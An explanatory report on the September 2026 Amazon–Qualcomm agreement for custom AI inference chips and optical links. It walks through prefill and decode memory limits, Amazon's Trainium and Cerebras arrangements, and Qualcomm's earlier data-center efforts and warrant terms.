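# The Amazon–Qualcomm custom AI chip agreement of September 2026

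## The agreement in brief and the ideas needed to follow it

On 8 September 2026 Qualcomm, a San Diego company best known for its mobile phone chips, announced an agreement to supply Amazon with several generations of custom chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The chips are for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and the two companies are working together on inference, which means running a finished AI model to produce answers. The announcement also covers optical links, which carry data between machines as light, at speeds up to 1.6 terabits per second (1.6T) and eventually faster (Qualcomm, 2026). Qualcomm also issued an Amazon affiliate a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until 3 September 2036. The warrant vests, or becomes usable, in portions that depend on certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders and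 actual purchases by Amazon, according to Qualcomm's law firm, Sidley (2026). The purchases that count towards vesting run up to $60 billion, which Manufacturing Dive describes as a maximum over ten years. Amazon made some initial purchase commitments but has not committed to spending $60 billion, as Channel Insider noted in *Amazon Could Acquire $4B Qualcomm Stake Under AWS AI Deal*.

### Training and inference

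A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets the weights by running the model on an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

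Training takes weeks, but people expect inference to produce an answer within seconds, as Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Inference also costs money every time someone asks a question, and they argue, writing from Google, that this running cost determines whether AI is economically viable. Yet chip designers long treated inference as a lesser version of training and ran it on scaled-down training hardware. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson knew of no graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) or tensor processing unit (TPU, Google's own AI chip) designed solely for language-model inference.

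### Prefill and decode

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and produces the first token of its answer. In the next phase, decode, the model writes the remaining tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the chip keeps intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, or KV cache.

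During prefill, the chip multiplies one matrix by another, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt. During decode, it multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, so it uses each weight for only one token before having to fetch it again. Prefill therefore tends to run as fast as the chip can calculate, and decode as fast as it can read its memory.

Engineers make this exact with the "roofline" model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies it to a wide range of chips. If P is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte read, then the chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of P and B × I. Memory bandwidth is therefore the limit when I is below P/B, and arithmetic is the limit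 when I is above it.

Patel and Singh list Nvidia's B200 at about 2,250 trillion operations per second and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which puts its break-even point at about 280 operations per byte. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so decode for a single user performs roughly one operation per byte, far below the break-even point. The table gives the times for a 4,000-token prompt and for one step of decode, calculated from the weights alone and at the chip's rated speeds, which real systems do not reach.

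| | Prefill, 4,000 tokens | Decode, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to read | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Time to read them | 17.5 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Operations to perform | 560 trillion | 0.14 trillion |
| Time to perform them | about 250 milliseconds | about 0.06 milliseconds |
| What sets the pace | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |

At 17.5 milliseconds per token, the chip can generate at most 57 tokens per second for this user, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their speed would nearly halve prefill time but barely speed up decode. Simulations in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) showed the same pattern, with a higher clock speed shortening prefill and memory bandwidth limiting the gain in decode.

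The KV cache slows generation further as the text grows, because the chip has to reread the whole cache for every new token. For a 70-billion-weight model of Meta's LLaMA-3 type, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000. At the longer length, the maximum speed drops from 57 tokens per second to about 44.

Operators avoid much of the waste by batching, which means serving many users together so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. In the example, the weights leave 52 of the B200's 192 gigabytes free, enough for the caches of about forty users with 4,000 tokens each. The chip would then read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds and produce forty tokens instead of one. But each user needs a separate cache, and at 128,000 tokens only one fits. Because users in a batch share the reading of the weights but not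 of the caches, Patel and Singh find that the cache-reading part of decode stays memory-bound at any batch size.

According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (measured on 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Nvidia has responded in some products by improving only the memory. Its H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the earlier H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, up from 3.35.

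Another response is to run prefill and decode on different machines, which *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on hardware for personal AI computers, describes as common in data centers. An operator can then choose a chip with ample arithmetic capacity for prefill and one with faster memory for decode. However, the prefill machine has to send the KV cache across the network. Over a single 1.6T link, sending the 42.9-gigabyte cache would take at least a fifth of a second.

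### Merchant chips and custom chips

A merchant chip is one that its maker designs and sells to any buyer, and Nvidia's GPUs are the leading example. A custom chip is designed to meet one customer's requirements. Company documents usually call it "customized silicon".

The merchant supplier spreads design costs over many buyers, and each buyer gets a product that others have already tested and written software for. Patel and Singh attribute the GPU's market position more to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the libraries around it than to the GPU's circuits. They cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of revenue from AI chips.

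A customer that orders its own chip can leave out functions it never uses and match the balance of arithmetic and memory to the models it runs. But it must pay the full design cost itself, and models may change before the chip has earned that money back. Patel and Singh conclude that specialized chips are the better choice where the work is stable and the volume very high. Few companies have that volume, and most of them are hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

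A chip can be specialized without being custom. Qualcomm's AI200 is a card for inference only, with 768 gigabytes of memory. It is highly specialized, but it is a merchant product, meaning that Qualcomm offers it to the market at large. The Amazon agreement concerns custom chips, and Qualcomm named no existing product when it announced the agreement.

### The stages of a custom chip project

A project starts with the architecture. Engineers decide what the chip has to do, how much arithmetic and memory it needs, how it will connect to other chips and how much power it may draw. At this stage they choose P and B, as defined above.

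In logic design, engineers turn the plan into a precise description of the circuits, written in a specialized programming language. This description, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies how data move between storage elements at each tick of the clock. Other engineers verify it in simulation, because a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip can cause months of delay. Software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

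Physical layout determines where each gate goes on the chip. Muse Semiconductor's *Backend Design & Manufacturing Services* lists the steps: dividing up the chip's area, placing the gates, distributing the clock signal, routing the wires, and checking the design against its timing requirements and the manufacturer's rules. These steps produce files that specify the exact geometry of each layer. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses the files to make the circuits on silicon wafers. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC.

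Next, in packaging, a contractor cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and mounts them in a protective case with electrical connections to the outside. Test equipment checks the circuits on the wafer and again after packaging. In the second test, according to AnySilicon, engineers confirm that the part works and that its electrical properties fall within limits.

These last stages have become much harder for AI chips. In *Custom Compute in the AI Era*, Marvell, which designs custom chips for other companies, puts a typical 1990 processor at about one million transistors and today's most advanced custom AI chips at about 100 billion, spread over several dies in one package. Besides the logic, engineers have to verify the signals between dies, the power supply, the heat and the mechanical stress.

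Few customers do all of this alone, and suppliers sell help from almost any starting point. Cadence's *Unmatched Expertise in ASIC Design From Concept to Production* describes a service in which the customer can supply a specification, finished RTL or a netlist, and receive layout files, wafers or fully tested parts. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip built for one kind of task.) AnandTech's *Marvell Unveils its Comprehensive Custom ASIC Offering* describes a similar range at Marvell, from designing the whole chip to laying out a customer's own design.

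A customer with its own chip engineers usually designs the architecture, and often the logic of the main computing circuits, because its knowledge of its own AI models is most useful there. It pays a supplier to do the layout and packaging and to manage the foundry and testing. It also buys finished circuit blocks that are hard to design and vary little between chips, such as the SerDes, which turns parallel data into a fast serial stream for a wire or fiber and back again. MediaTek's *Custom ASIC Solution* offers this arrangement, combining the supplier's blocks with the customer's before MediaTek arranges manufacture, testing and assembly. How much work the customer hands over depends on its staff. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and services, finds that customers often need outside help with RTL and verification too.

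According to Creative Strategies' *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, suppliers that take on the broadest scope of work earn the highest profit margins, while those that mainly handle layout and production earn lower ones.

Qualcomm sells services for most stages of custom chip development. Its *Custom Silicon* page lists manufacturing know-how, ready-made blocks for computing and data transfer, and packaging. Alphawave Semi, a connectivity specialist whose purchase Qualcomm completed in December 2025, offered custom work from architecture through to tested chips, according to TSMC's *Alphawave Semi, Custom Silicon*. Qualcomm's announcement did not specify which stages it performs for Amazon. Its chief financial officer, Akash Palkhiwala, spoke the same day of multi-product "manufacturing", according to Fierce Network's *Qualcomm pivots toward data centers with Amazon custom-silicon deal*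 (2026). Because Qualcomm relies on outside foundries for its processors, "manufacturing" could refer to a narrow role or a wide one.

### Warrants

A warrant is a right to buy shares from the company that issued it, at a fixed price, until a set date. It becomes more valuable as the share price rises above that fixed price. A supplier may give a customer a warrant to win business without paying cash or openly cutting its prices. If the warrant vests as the customer makes purchases, the customer gains by buying more. The supplier's other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company once it issues the new shares.

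### Qualcomm's fiscal calendar

Qualcomm's financial year ends on the last Sunday in September, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The year usually has 52 weeks, in four quarters of 13 weeks each, and occasionally has 53. Fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027 both have 52. Qualcomm announced the Amazon agreement in the last three weeks of fiscal 2026, which ended on 27 September 2026.

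| Fiscal quarter | Usual name | End date, fiscal 2026 | End date, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December quarter | 28 December 2025 | 27 December 2026 |
| Second | March quarter | 29 March 2026 | 28 March 2027 |
| Third | June quarter | 28 June 2026 | 27 June 2027 |
| Fourth | September quarter | 27 September 2026 | 26 September 2027 |

Amazon's financial year is the calendar year, so the December quarter is Amazon's fourth and Qualcomm's first. Fiscal years also matter when reading long-range targets. Reuters, in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* (2026), wrote that Qualcomm expects $15 billion of data-center chip revenue "by 2029", but the target is for fiscal 2029, which ends on 30 September of that year under Qualcomm's rule.

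Qualcomm publishes its results about a month after each quarter ends. In 2026 it published first-quarter results on 4 February, second-quarter results on 29 April and third-quarter results on 29 July. Palkhiwala said in September that revenue from Amazon would start in the December quarter, which ends on 27 December 2026. If Qualcomm keeps to its usual timing, it will report that quarter's results in late January or early February 2027.

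## Amazon's own chips and their outside suppliers, 2015 to August 2026

Amazon had been designing chips for more than ten years when it reached its agreement with Qualcomm. It entered the business in January 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, a young Israeli company, for an estimated $350 million to $400 million, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. Amazon's chip design group is still called Annapurna. Part of the group works in a laboratory in Austin, Texas, which Erlichman's *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* (2026) describes.

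### From server cards to AI chips

Annapurna's early work for AWS went into Nitro, a family of cards that handle a server's networking, storage traffic and security. This frees up time on the main processor that AWS can rent to customers. In 2018 Amazon introduced its own main processor, Graviton, a general-purpose chip (a central processing unit, or CPU) that uses technology from the British company Arm. Graviton competes with Intel's and AMD's x86 processors.

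CPUs matter to AI services too. An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, relies on the CPU to run tools, coordinate the steps and apply safety checks. Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* gives AWS's view that this work accounts for 80% of an agent's computing. The analyst's report, which calls the $60 billion in its title a ceiling, also puts the price-performance of Graviton5, the latest version of Amazon's CPU, roughly 40% above that of x86 processors. Amazon therefore had little need of another company's CPU by 2026.

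Amazon's first AI chip was Inferentia, an inference-only chip that it announced in 2018 and began renting out in 2019. Trainium, for training, followed in 2020 and reached customers in 2022. After a second Inferentia in 2023, Amazon concentrated on Trainium and offered it for both training and inference. AWS calls Trainium3 its fourth-generation AI chip, a count that must include Inferentia.

### Trainium3

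Trainium3 was the current generation in mid-2026. AWS had made it generally available on 2 December 2025 (*Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, AWS, 2025). It is Amazon's first AI chip made on a 3-nanometer process, and it uses HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made of stacked memory chips next to the processor.

The table compares it with Trainium2. The arithmetic speeds are for FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The Trainium2 memory figures are calculated from the improvement ratios that AWS gives. Its arithmetic speed is calculated from the 20.8 petaflops that Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) gives for a 16-chip server. The break-even point is P/B from the roofline model.

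| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | about 2.9 TB per second | 4.9 TB per second |
| Peak arithmetic per chip | 1.3 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops |
| Break-even point | about 450 operations per byte | about 510 operations per byte |
| Chips in the largest UltraServer | 64 | 144 |
| Peak arithmetic per UltraServer | about 83 petaflops | 362 petaflops |

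An UltraServer is a group of servers that works as one large machine. According to AWS's technical documentation, the largest Trainium3 version has 36 servers with four chips each, and two levels of switches let every chip exchange data with every other. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* lists a total of 20.7 terabytes of memory and 706 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip, and many of them send each token to a few specialized sub-networks, or "experts", which may be on different chips. Amazon can join UltraServers into clusters of hundreds of thousands of Trainium3 chips.

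Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises up to 4.4 times the computing performance of the previous UltraServer. More than half of that gain comes from using 144 chips instead of 64. Each chip has about 1.9 times the computing performance of its predecessor.

Trainium3 has slightly less memory bandwidth per unit of FP8 arithmetic than Trainium2, although AWS also advertises an "improved memory-to-compute balance". By AWS's published figures, its FP8 arithmetic rate is 1.9 times Trainium2's, but its bandwidth is only 1.7 times as high. A 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight occupies 70 gigabytes, which one chip needs about 14 milliseconds to read for each token. That limits the chip to about 70 tokens per second for a single user, while the arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Splitting the model over many chips raises the limit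 because they read their portions at the same time, but they have to exchange results at every step. Like Nvidia's GPUs, Trainium3 is therefore better suited to prefill than to decode.

Trainium's two most important users are the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has named AWS its primary training partner and both trains and runs its models on Trainium, according to Amazon (2026). OpenAI is to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, a measure of electrical power. Both are demanding customers, but Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* points out that AWS is investing billions of dollars in each of them, which must have some bearing on their loyalty to its chips.

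### Who did which part of the work

Amazon probably designs the architecture itself and buys the later stages from outside suppliers, as other customers with their own chip engineers do, but the public evidence does not show who did what for each generation. AWS's product page presents Trainium3 as Amazon's own chip and names no outside designer.

Marvell is the supplier with the clearest public agreement. On 2 December 2024 Marvell (2024) announced an expansion of its existing relationship with AWS, in the form of a five-year agreement covering several generations of products. These are the products on its list:

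| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Custom AI products | Marvell gave no details |
| Optical DSPs | Clean up and correct the data stream in optical modules |
| Active electrical cable DSPs | Do the same job in copper cables, over short distances |
| PCIe retimers | Refresh signals on the standard link between chips in a server |
| Data center interconnect modules | Carry data as light between separate data centers |
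| Ethernet switching chips | Direct traffic between machines on a network |

Of the items in the agreement, only custom AI products could cover Trainium, and Marvell did not name the chip. Futurum's reading that the agreement includes custom chips of the Trainium era is reasonable, but it is an inference. The companies did not disclose the agreement's value, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Marvell Technology signs five year cloud computing deal with AWS*. Marvell is also a customer of AWS, since it agreed to run its chip-design software on AWS's computers. If the agreement lasts its full term, it will end in late 2029, so Qualcomm will be supplying Amazon alongside Marvell, whose contract already covers custom AI products and optical DSPs.

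The evidence for the other suppliers is thinner. Press reports have linked Trainium to Alchip, a Taiwanese company that lays out other firms' chips and arranges their production, but neither AWS's Trainium3 page nor Marvell's announcement mentions Alchip. Duprey (2026), in *Amazon Just Handed Qualcomm a Slice of AWS's AI Buildout*, calls Broadcom the incumbent supplier in AWS's custom-chip strategy without saying which chip it worked on. Futurum instead describes Broadcom as a maker of the switching chips and DSPs found in most AI networks. A company could do a lot of that business with AWS without helping to design Trainium.

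Nvidia has supplied finished GPUs throughout this period, and AWS rents them out alongside its own chips. TSMC manufactures both Trainium and Nvidia's processors, so Amazon's design work has given it an alternative to Nvidia but not to TSMC.

### Trainium for prefill, Cerebras for decode

On 13 March 2026 Amazon announced an arrangement to use a competing AI chip in its own inference system. The chip comes from Cerebras, a California company that makes a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer. The two companies' machines split the work on each request inside Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that lets customers use AI models without managing the servers.

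Trainium handles prefill and builds the KV cache, and Cerebras's CS-3 system handles decode. AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter network links the Trainium servers to the CS-3. Amazon says it splits the work this way because the two stages need different amounts of arithmetic and bandwidth.

The Cerebras chip is an extreme case of a decode processor. In its May 2026 share prospectus, Cerebras lists 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth. That is less than a third of Trainium3's memory and about 4,300 times its bandwidth. This is because Cerebras uses SRAM, which stores data in transistors on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but it is more expensive and takes up more space.

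With that much bandwidth, other parts of the process limit the chip's speed more than bandwidth does. Cerebras cites 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, yet claims answers only up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems. Memory capacity is the more serious constraint. A 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight needs two wafers just for the weights, and the 42.9-gigabyte cache from the earlier example, for one user with 128,000 tokens of text, would almost fill a third.

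The result is a trade-off between speed, the number of tokens per second that one user receives, and throughput, the number that the whole system produces for all its users. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told investors in August that GPUs can achieve high throughput at low speed, whereas Cerebras offers very high speed and moderate throughput (Zhitong Finance, *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, in translation). Moving prefill elsewhere leaves the expensive wafers free for decode. Cerebras (2026) claims that this gives five times as much capacity for fast tokens in the same amount of hardware, but that is a supplier's estimate for a service that had not yet opened.

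The split makes the system less flexible. An operator has to decide in advance how many machines of each type to install, based on the usual lengths of prompts and answers. If customers start to send shorter prompts and ask for longer answers, the prefill machines stand idle while requests queue for decode. IEEE ComSoc accordingly describes the divided system as ideal for large, stable workloads. Most customers have a changing mix, and for them it is still better to use one type of machine for both stages. AWS and Cerebras plan to support both setups. The fast service is not meant for everyone, and Feldman said there will be cheaper options for customers who want slow inference.

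Progress was slower than the announcement suggested. In March Amazon expected the service to launch within "the next couple of months", but in August Cerebras (2026) expected to bring the divided system to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, some months after a similar one it had built with AMD. The prospectus describes the AWS contract as a binding term sheet, which sets the main terms ahead of a full agreement. Cerebras had $25.4 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, but Feldman told investors that none of it came from AWS.

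By August 2026, Amazon had publicly committed to dividing inference between Trainium and a competitor's chips, but it had not placed orders large enough to show up in its supplier's backlog. Amazon described Trainium as optimized for prefill, rather than as the right chip for all inference, and gave the stage that usually takes longer to the competitor. Burke (2026), in *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration*, considered this division a significant departure from inference built around GPUs.

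Bedrock makes such a division easier. Its customers ask for a model and receive text without needing to know which chips produced it, so Amazon can change the hardware without asking them to rewrite their programs. Amazon also kept the prefill stage, the network and the customer relationship. A second supplier of decode chips could fit into the same system, and Futurum sees an opening there for Qualcomm, though Qualcomm has not said its chips will do this job.

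### Amazon's reasons, and the evidence on cost

Amazon says it makes its own chips mainly to lower the cost of each unit of work, which for inference means the cost per token. It also wants more computing from each megawatt, because electricity is expensive and each data center's supply is limited. AWS says that Trainium3 produces over five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2 at a similar speed for each user. Amazon also wants to depend less on Nvidia. In his April 2025 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that most AI so far had relied on one chip provider, whose chips were expensive.

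Making its own chips also reduces Amazon's need to wait for other firms' products, which matters at the rate it is building. Amazon made $53.1 billion of cash capital expenditures in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and Duprey reports that it was on course to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027. But its own chips don't protect it from every shortage. Cerebras lists HBM and 3-nanometer manufacturing among the things in short supply in 2026, and Trainium3 needs both. The Cerebras chip uses on-chip memory and an older 5-nanometer process instead, so buying it gives Amazon some protection against those shortages.

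The best-known figure for savings dates from December 2024, when Amazon claimed that Trainium2 servers offered 30–40% better price-performance than its then-current GPU servers, the P5e and P5en, which contain Nvidia's H200. Price-performance is the amount of work per dollar, so the same work would cost a customer about 23–29% less.

The figure is weaker evidence of Amazon's own costs than it seems, because it compares two rental prices that Amazon sets. Amazon could make Trainium look cheaper by accepting a lower profit on it or by charging more for GPUs. A faster generation, which includes the B200, was also about to replace the H200. On its product page, AWS compares Trainium3 numerically only with Trainium2, and otherwise claims better price-performance than "legacy AI accelerators", which it does not name.

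Trainium3 has 4.9 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the B200 has 8, so when bandwidth limits speed, a Trainium3 should do roughly 61% as much work as a B200. It saves money on decode only if buying and running it costs Amazon less than 61% as much. That is plausible because Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70% in recent years, so producing its chips accounts for less than a third of what customers pay. Amazon avoids that margin, but it has to pay for its own design staff, its suppliers' margins and the software.

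Software costs are the hardest of these to see from outside. AWS says that existing programs in PyTorch and JAX, the usual tools for building models, run on Trainium without code changes, but it also provides a low-level interface for engineers who want to write their own routines to get more out of the chip. A customer the size of Anthropic can afford such engineers and spread their cost over a very large amount of computing. For a smaller customer, the work may cost as much as the chips save, especially if its programs already run well on Nvidia's CUDA.

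Independent opinion has become more favorable with each generation. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, recall that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, wrote at the time of Trainium2 that Amazon was on a path to "eventually" offering competitive chips. A year later the firm called Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's inexpensive own-brand goods and Google's AI chip. The name is praise for value more than for speed, which fits the arithmetic above.

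Sales also provide evidence. On the second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that the chip business had passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion and was growing by triple-digit percentages (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). Design costs are largely fixed, so volume on this scale makes them easier to recover. But revenue does not measure savings, and because Amazon rented out its chips rather than selling them, the figure depends on the same rental prices as the claim about Trainium2.

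Selling Trainium to buyers with their own data centers would be a stricter test, because they could compare it with Nvidia's chips on total cost of ownership. On the same call, Jassy said for the first time that there was a "real chance" of such sales. Amazon has since confirmed them for late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

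## Qualcomm's route into data-center chips, 2017 to August 2026

Amazon already had data centers when it learned to make chips for them, whereas Qualcomm had decades of experience with phone chips but no established business with the companies that run servers. Its first serious attempt to build that business failed within about a year.

### Centriq

In November 2017 Qualcomm (2017) launched the Centriq 2400, a general-purpose server processor, after more than four years of development. Like Amazon's later Graviton, it used Arm technology. It had up to 48 cores running at up to 2.6 gigahertz, and Samsung made it on a 10-nanometer process that no other server processor yet used. The 48-core model cost $1,995. Qualcomm claimed it offered more than four times the performance per dollar of Intel's fastest Xeon, and up to 45% more performance per watt. Microsoft, Google and Alibaba spoke in support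 of the chip at its launch. Qualcomm did not name Amazon among the participants.

By May 2018 Bloomberg was reporting that Qualcomm wanted to sell or close its server-chip business. *Qualcomm President Says Chip Maker Will Stay in Server Business* (Burt, 2018) reports that Cristiano Amon, then Qualcomm's president and now its chief executive, replied in June that the company would keep making server chips, but only for hyperscalers and other large cloud companies. The customers he mentioned were Chinese. Later that year The Information reported that Qualcomm had cut the division from about 1,000 people to 50, which Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm Leaves Centriq 2400 Server Chip to the Chinese* treats as effectively an exit. Qualcomm's joint venture with Guizhou Province still planned to sell a nearly identical processor in China.

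Centriq's trouble lay partly in software. Intel supplied more than 90% of server chips at the time, and most server programs were compiled only for x86 processors. To use an Arm chip, a buyer has to recompile and retest its programs, which a company that buys ready-made software cannot do. Amon said the opportunity for Arm was limited to "a few players where you don't have the software x86 barrier". AMD added to the difficulty in June 2017 by introducing its Epyc processors, which gave buyers a cheaper alternative to Intel that ran their existing software. Slow hardware does not seem to have been the problem. The Next Platform, writing when the rumor of a closure broke, judged that Centriq compared well with Intel's Xeons.

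Qualcomm also lost patience with Centriq, and it gave up when it did because of a takeover fight. Its rival Broadcom was attempting a hostile takeover, for $117 billion by Burt's account, and Qualcomm promised shareholders $1 billion of cost cuts in its defense. President Trump blocked the bid in March 2018, but the cuts went ahead. The Next Platform put the cost of developing Centriq at only $100 million to $125 million, but competing with Intel would have taken several more generations of chips and years of work with software companies. The need for that software work explains why Qualcomm had so little server business to defend.

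The few customers without a software barrier could also design their own processors. The Next Platform wrote in 2018 that none of the largest cloud companies wanted to, but Amazon introduced its own processor, Graviton, that year.

### The Cloud AI 100 and Nuvia

Qualcomm tried again in April 2019 with the Cloud AI 100, an accelerator for inference only (Qualcomm, 2019). AI models were a more promising way into data centers than ordinary server programs, because developers write them with a few common tools, which a supplier can adapt to its own chip. Qualcomm sent the first units to selected customers in September 2020 and gave their top speed as 400 trillion operations per second (Qualcomm, 2020).

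AWS became the first public cloud to offer the card in November 2023, when it began renting out servers called DL2q, each with eight Cloud AI 100 Standard cards (AWS, 2023). Qualcomm was therefore supplying AI hardware for Amazon's data centers almost three years before the agreement of September 2026.

The DL2q was a poor fit for large language models. *Amazon EC2 DL2q instance for cost-efficient, high-performance AI inference*, in which Roy gives figures on Qualcomm's behalf, reports that its eight cards together perform 2.8 petaops on one-byte integers but have only 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.088 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Their break-even point is thus about 2,600 operations per byte, five times Trainium3's. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would fit, but the cards would need 64 milliseconds to read it for every token. That limits the whole server to about 16 tokens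 per second for one user, compared with about 70 for a single Trainium3.

Qualcomm had designed the chip for other work. Each chip has 126 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, which suits small models and large batches. Of the more than 300 models that Roy lists as supported, 40 generate text. Most of the others recognize images, help cars drive or analyze language in older ways. Developers could also use DL2q to test models meant for phones and cars that contain the same Qualcomm technology. Qualcomm's *Development Hardware* page still listed DL2q in November 2026. Amon later described this period as "early experimentation" that helped the company develop its software.

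In March 2021 Qualcomm (2021) completed the purchase of Nuvia, a startup, for $1.4 billion. Former Apple engineers had founded Nuvia to make data-center processors, according to S&P Global (2021). But Apple had begun to use its own processors in laptops, and Qualcomm announced that Nuvia's first designs would go into high-performance laptops, with phones and cars to follow. Qualcomm did not mention a server processor. The processor cores that grew out of this work, called Oryon, went into laptops and phones, and Qualcomm did not announce a server chip based on them until 2026.

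### The loss of Apple and the weak phone market

Qualcomm could treat data centers as a side business as long as its phone business kept growing. In the September quarter of 2025, revenue from phone chips was still up 14% on the year before. The table compares that quarter with the June quarter of 2026, using the company's figures from Refinitiv's *Q4 2025 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2025) and LSEG's *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

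| | September quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $11.3 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Chip revenue | $9.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| of which phones | $7.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
| of which cars | about $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| of which other connected devices | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Licensing revenue | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

The June quarter is usually the weakest for phones, so the season accounts for part of the fall. Two other causes will last longer.

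Apple is replacing Qualcomm's modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network, with its own. Three of the four iPhones launched in September 2025 used Qualcomm's modems. Qualcomm had expected a 20% share of the 2026 models, but in July 2026 Palkhiwala said the share would be "materially lower". He forecast that revenue from Apple would halve between the September and December quarters. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated Qualcomm's revenue from Apple at about $7.5 billion for fiscal 2026, which Palkhiwala called "a fair range". For fiscal 2027, Palkhiwala expected less than Qualcomm's earlier forecast of about $2 billion, which implied a fall of at least $5 billion in annual revenue.

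The final step came sooner than planned because Qualcomm was short of manufacturing capacity. Rasgon asked whether the company was starving Apple of chips to use the silicon elsewhere. Palkhiwala said he wouldn't describe it that way, but confirmed that supply constraints had played a part.

Sales to Android phone makers were weak too, because memory had become expensive. AI data centers, the market Qualcomm was trying to enter, were buying so much memory that phones cost more to build, and manufacturers made fewer of them or chose cheaper processors. Palkhiwala estimated that this had reduced Qualcomm's Android revenue by 20% from the year before and its earnings by more than $1.50 per share.

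Qualcomm's sales of car chips grew 61% in a year, but from a small base. Its long-term plan of November 2024 set a target of $22 billion in revenue from everything other than phones by fiscal 2029, but included no figure for data centers.

### AI200, AI250 and HUMAIN

Qualcomm returned to the data center in October 2025 with two inference products, the AI200 and AI250, which it sells as chips, cards and complete racks. The AI200 uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory found in phones. LPDDR5X costs less per gigabyte than HBM, and a card can hold much more of it. The AI200 has 768 gigabytes, more than five times as much as a Trainium3.

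That much memory lets a card serve many users with long texts. A 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight leaves almost 700 gigabytes free, enough for sixteen of the 42.9-gigabyte caches in the earlier example, where the B200 had room for one. But the card must read all of this data at every decode step. Qualcomm's later comparisons with the AI250 imply a bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second for the AI200, so each step would take about a tenth of a second, and each of the sixteen users would receive at most ten tokens per second. The AI200 can serve many users economically, and Qualcomm meant the AI250 to add speed.

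On the November 2025 call, the analyst Chris Caso asked whether Qualcomm's use of ordinary memory was a first step or a different philosophy. Amon said it was a different approach, and that the best architecture for inference might be something other than a GPU with HBM.

The first customer was HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, with a target of 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 systems starting in 2026. That is a tenth of the Trainium capacity that OpenAI is to use. Amon would not say how much revenue HUMAIN would bring. The bank Wells Fargo later estimated that deploying the AI200 would cost $3.5 billion per gigawatt, according to Zafar's *Amazon Could Turn to Qualcomm's 768GB AI200 Chips*. At that rate, HUMAIN's 200 megawatts would cost about $700 million to deploy.

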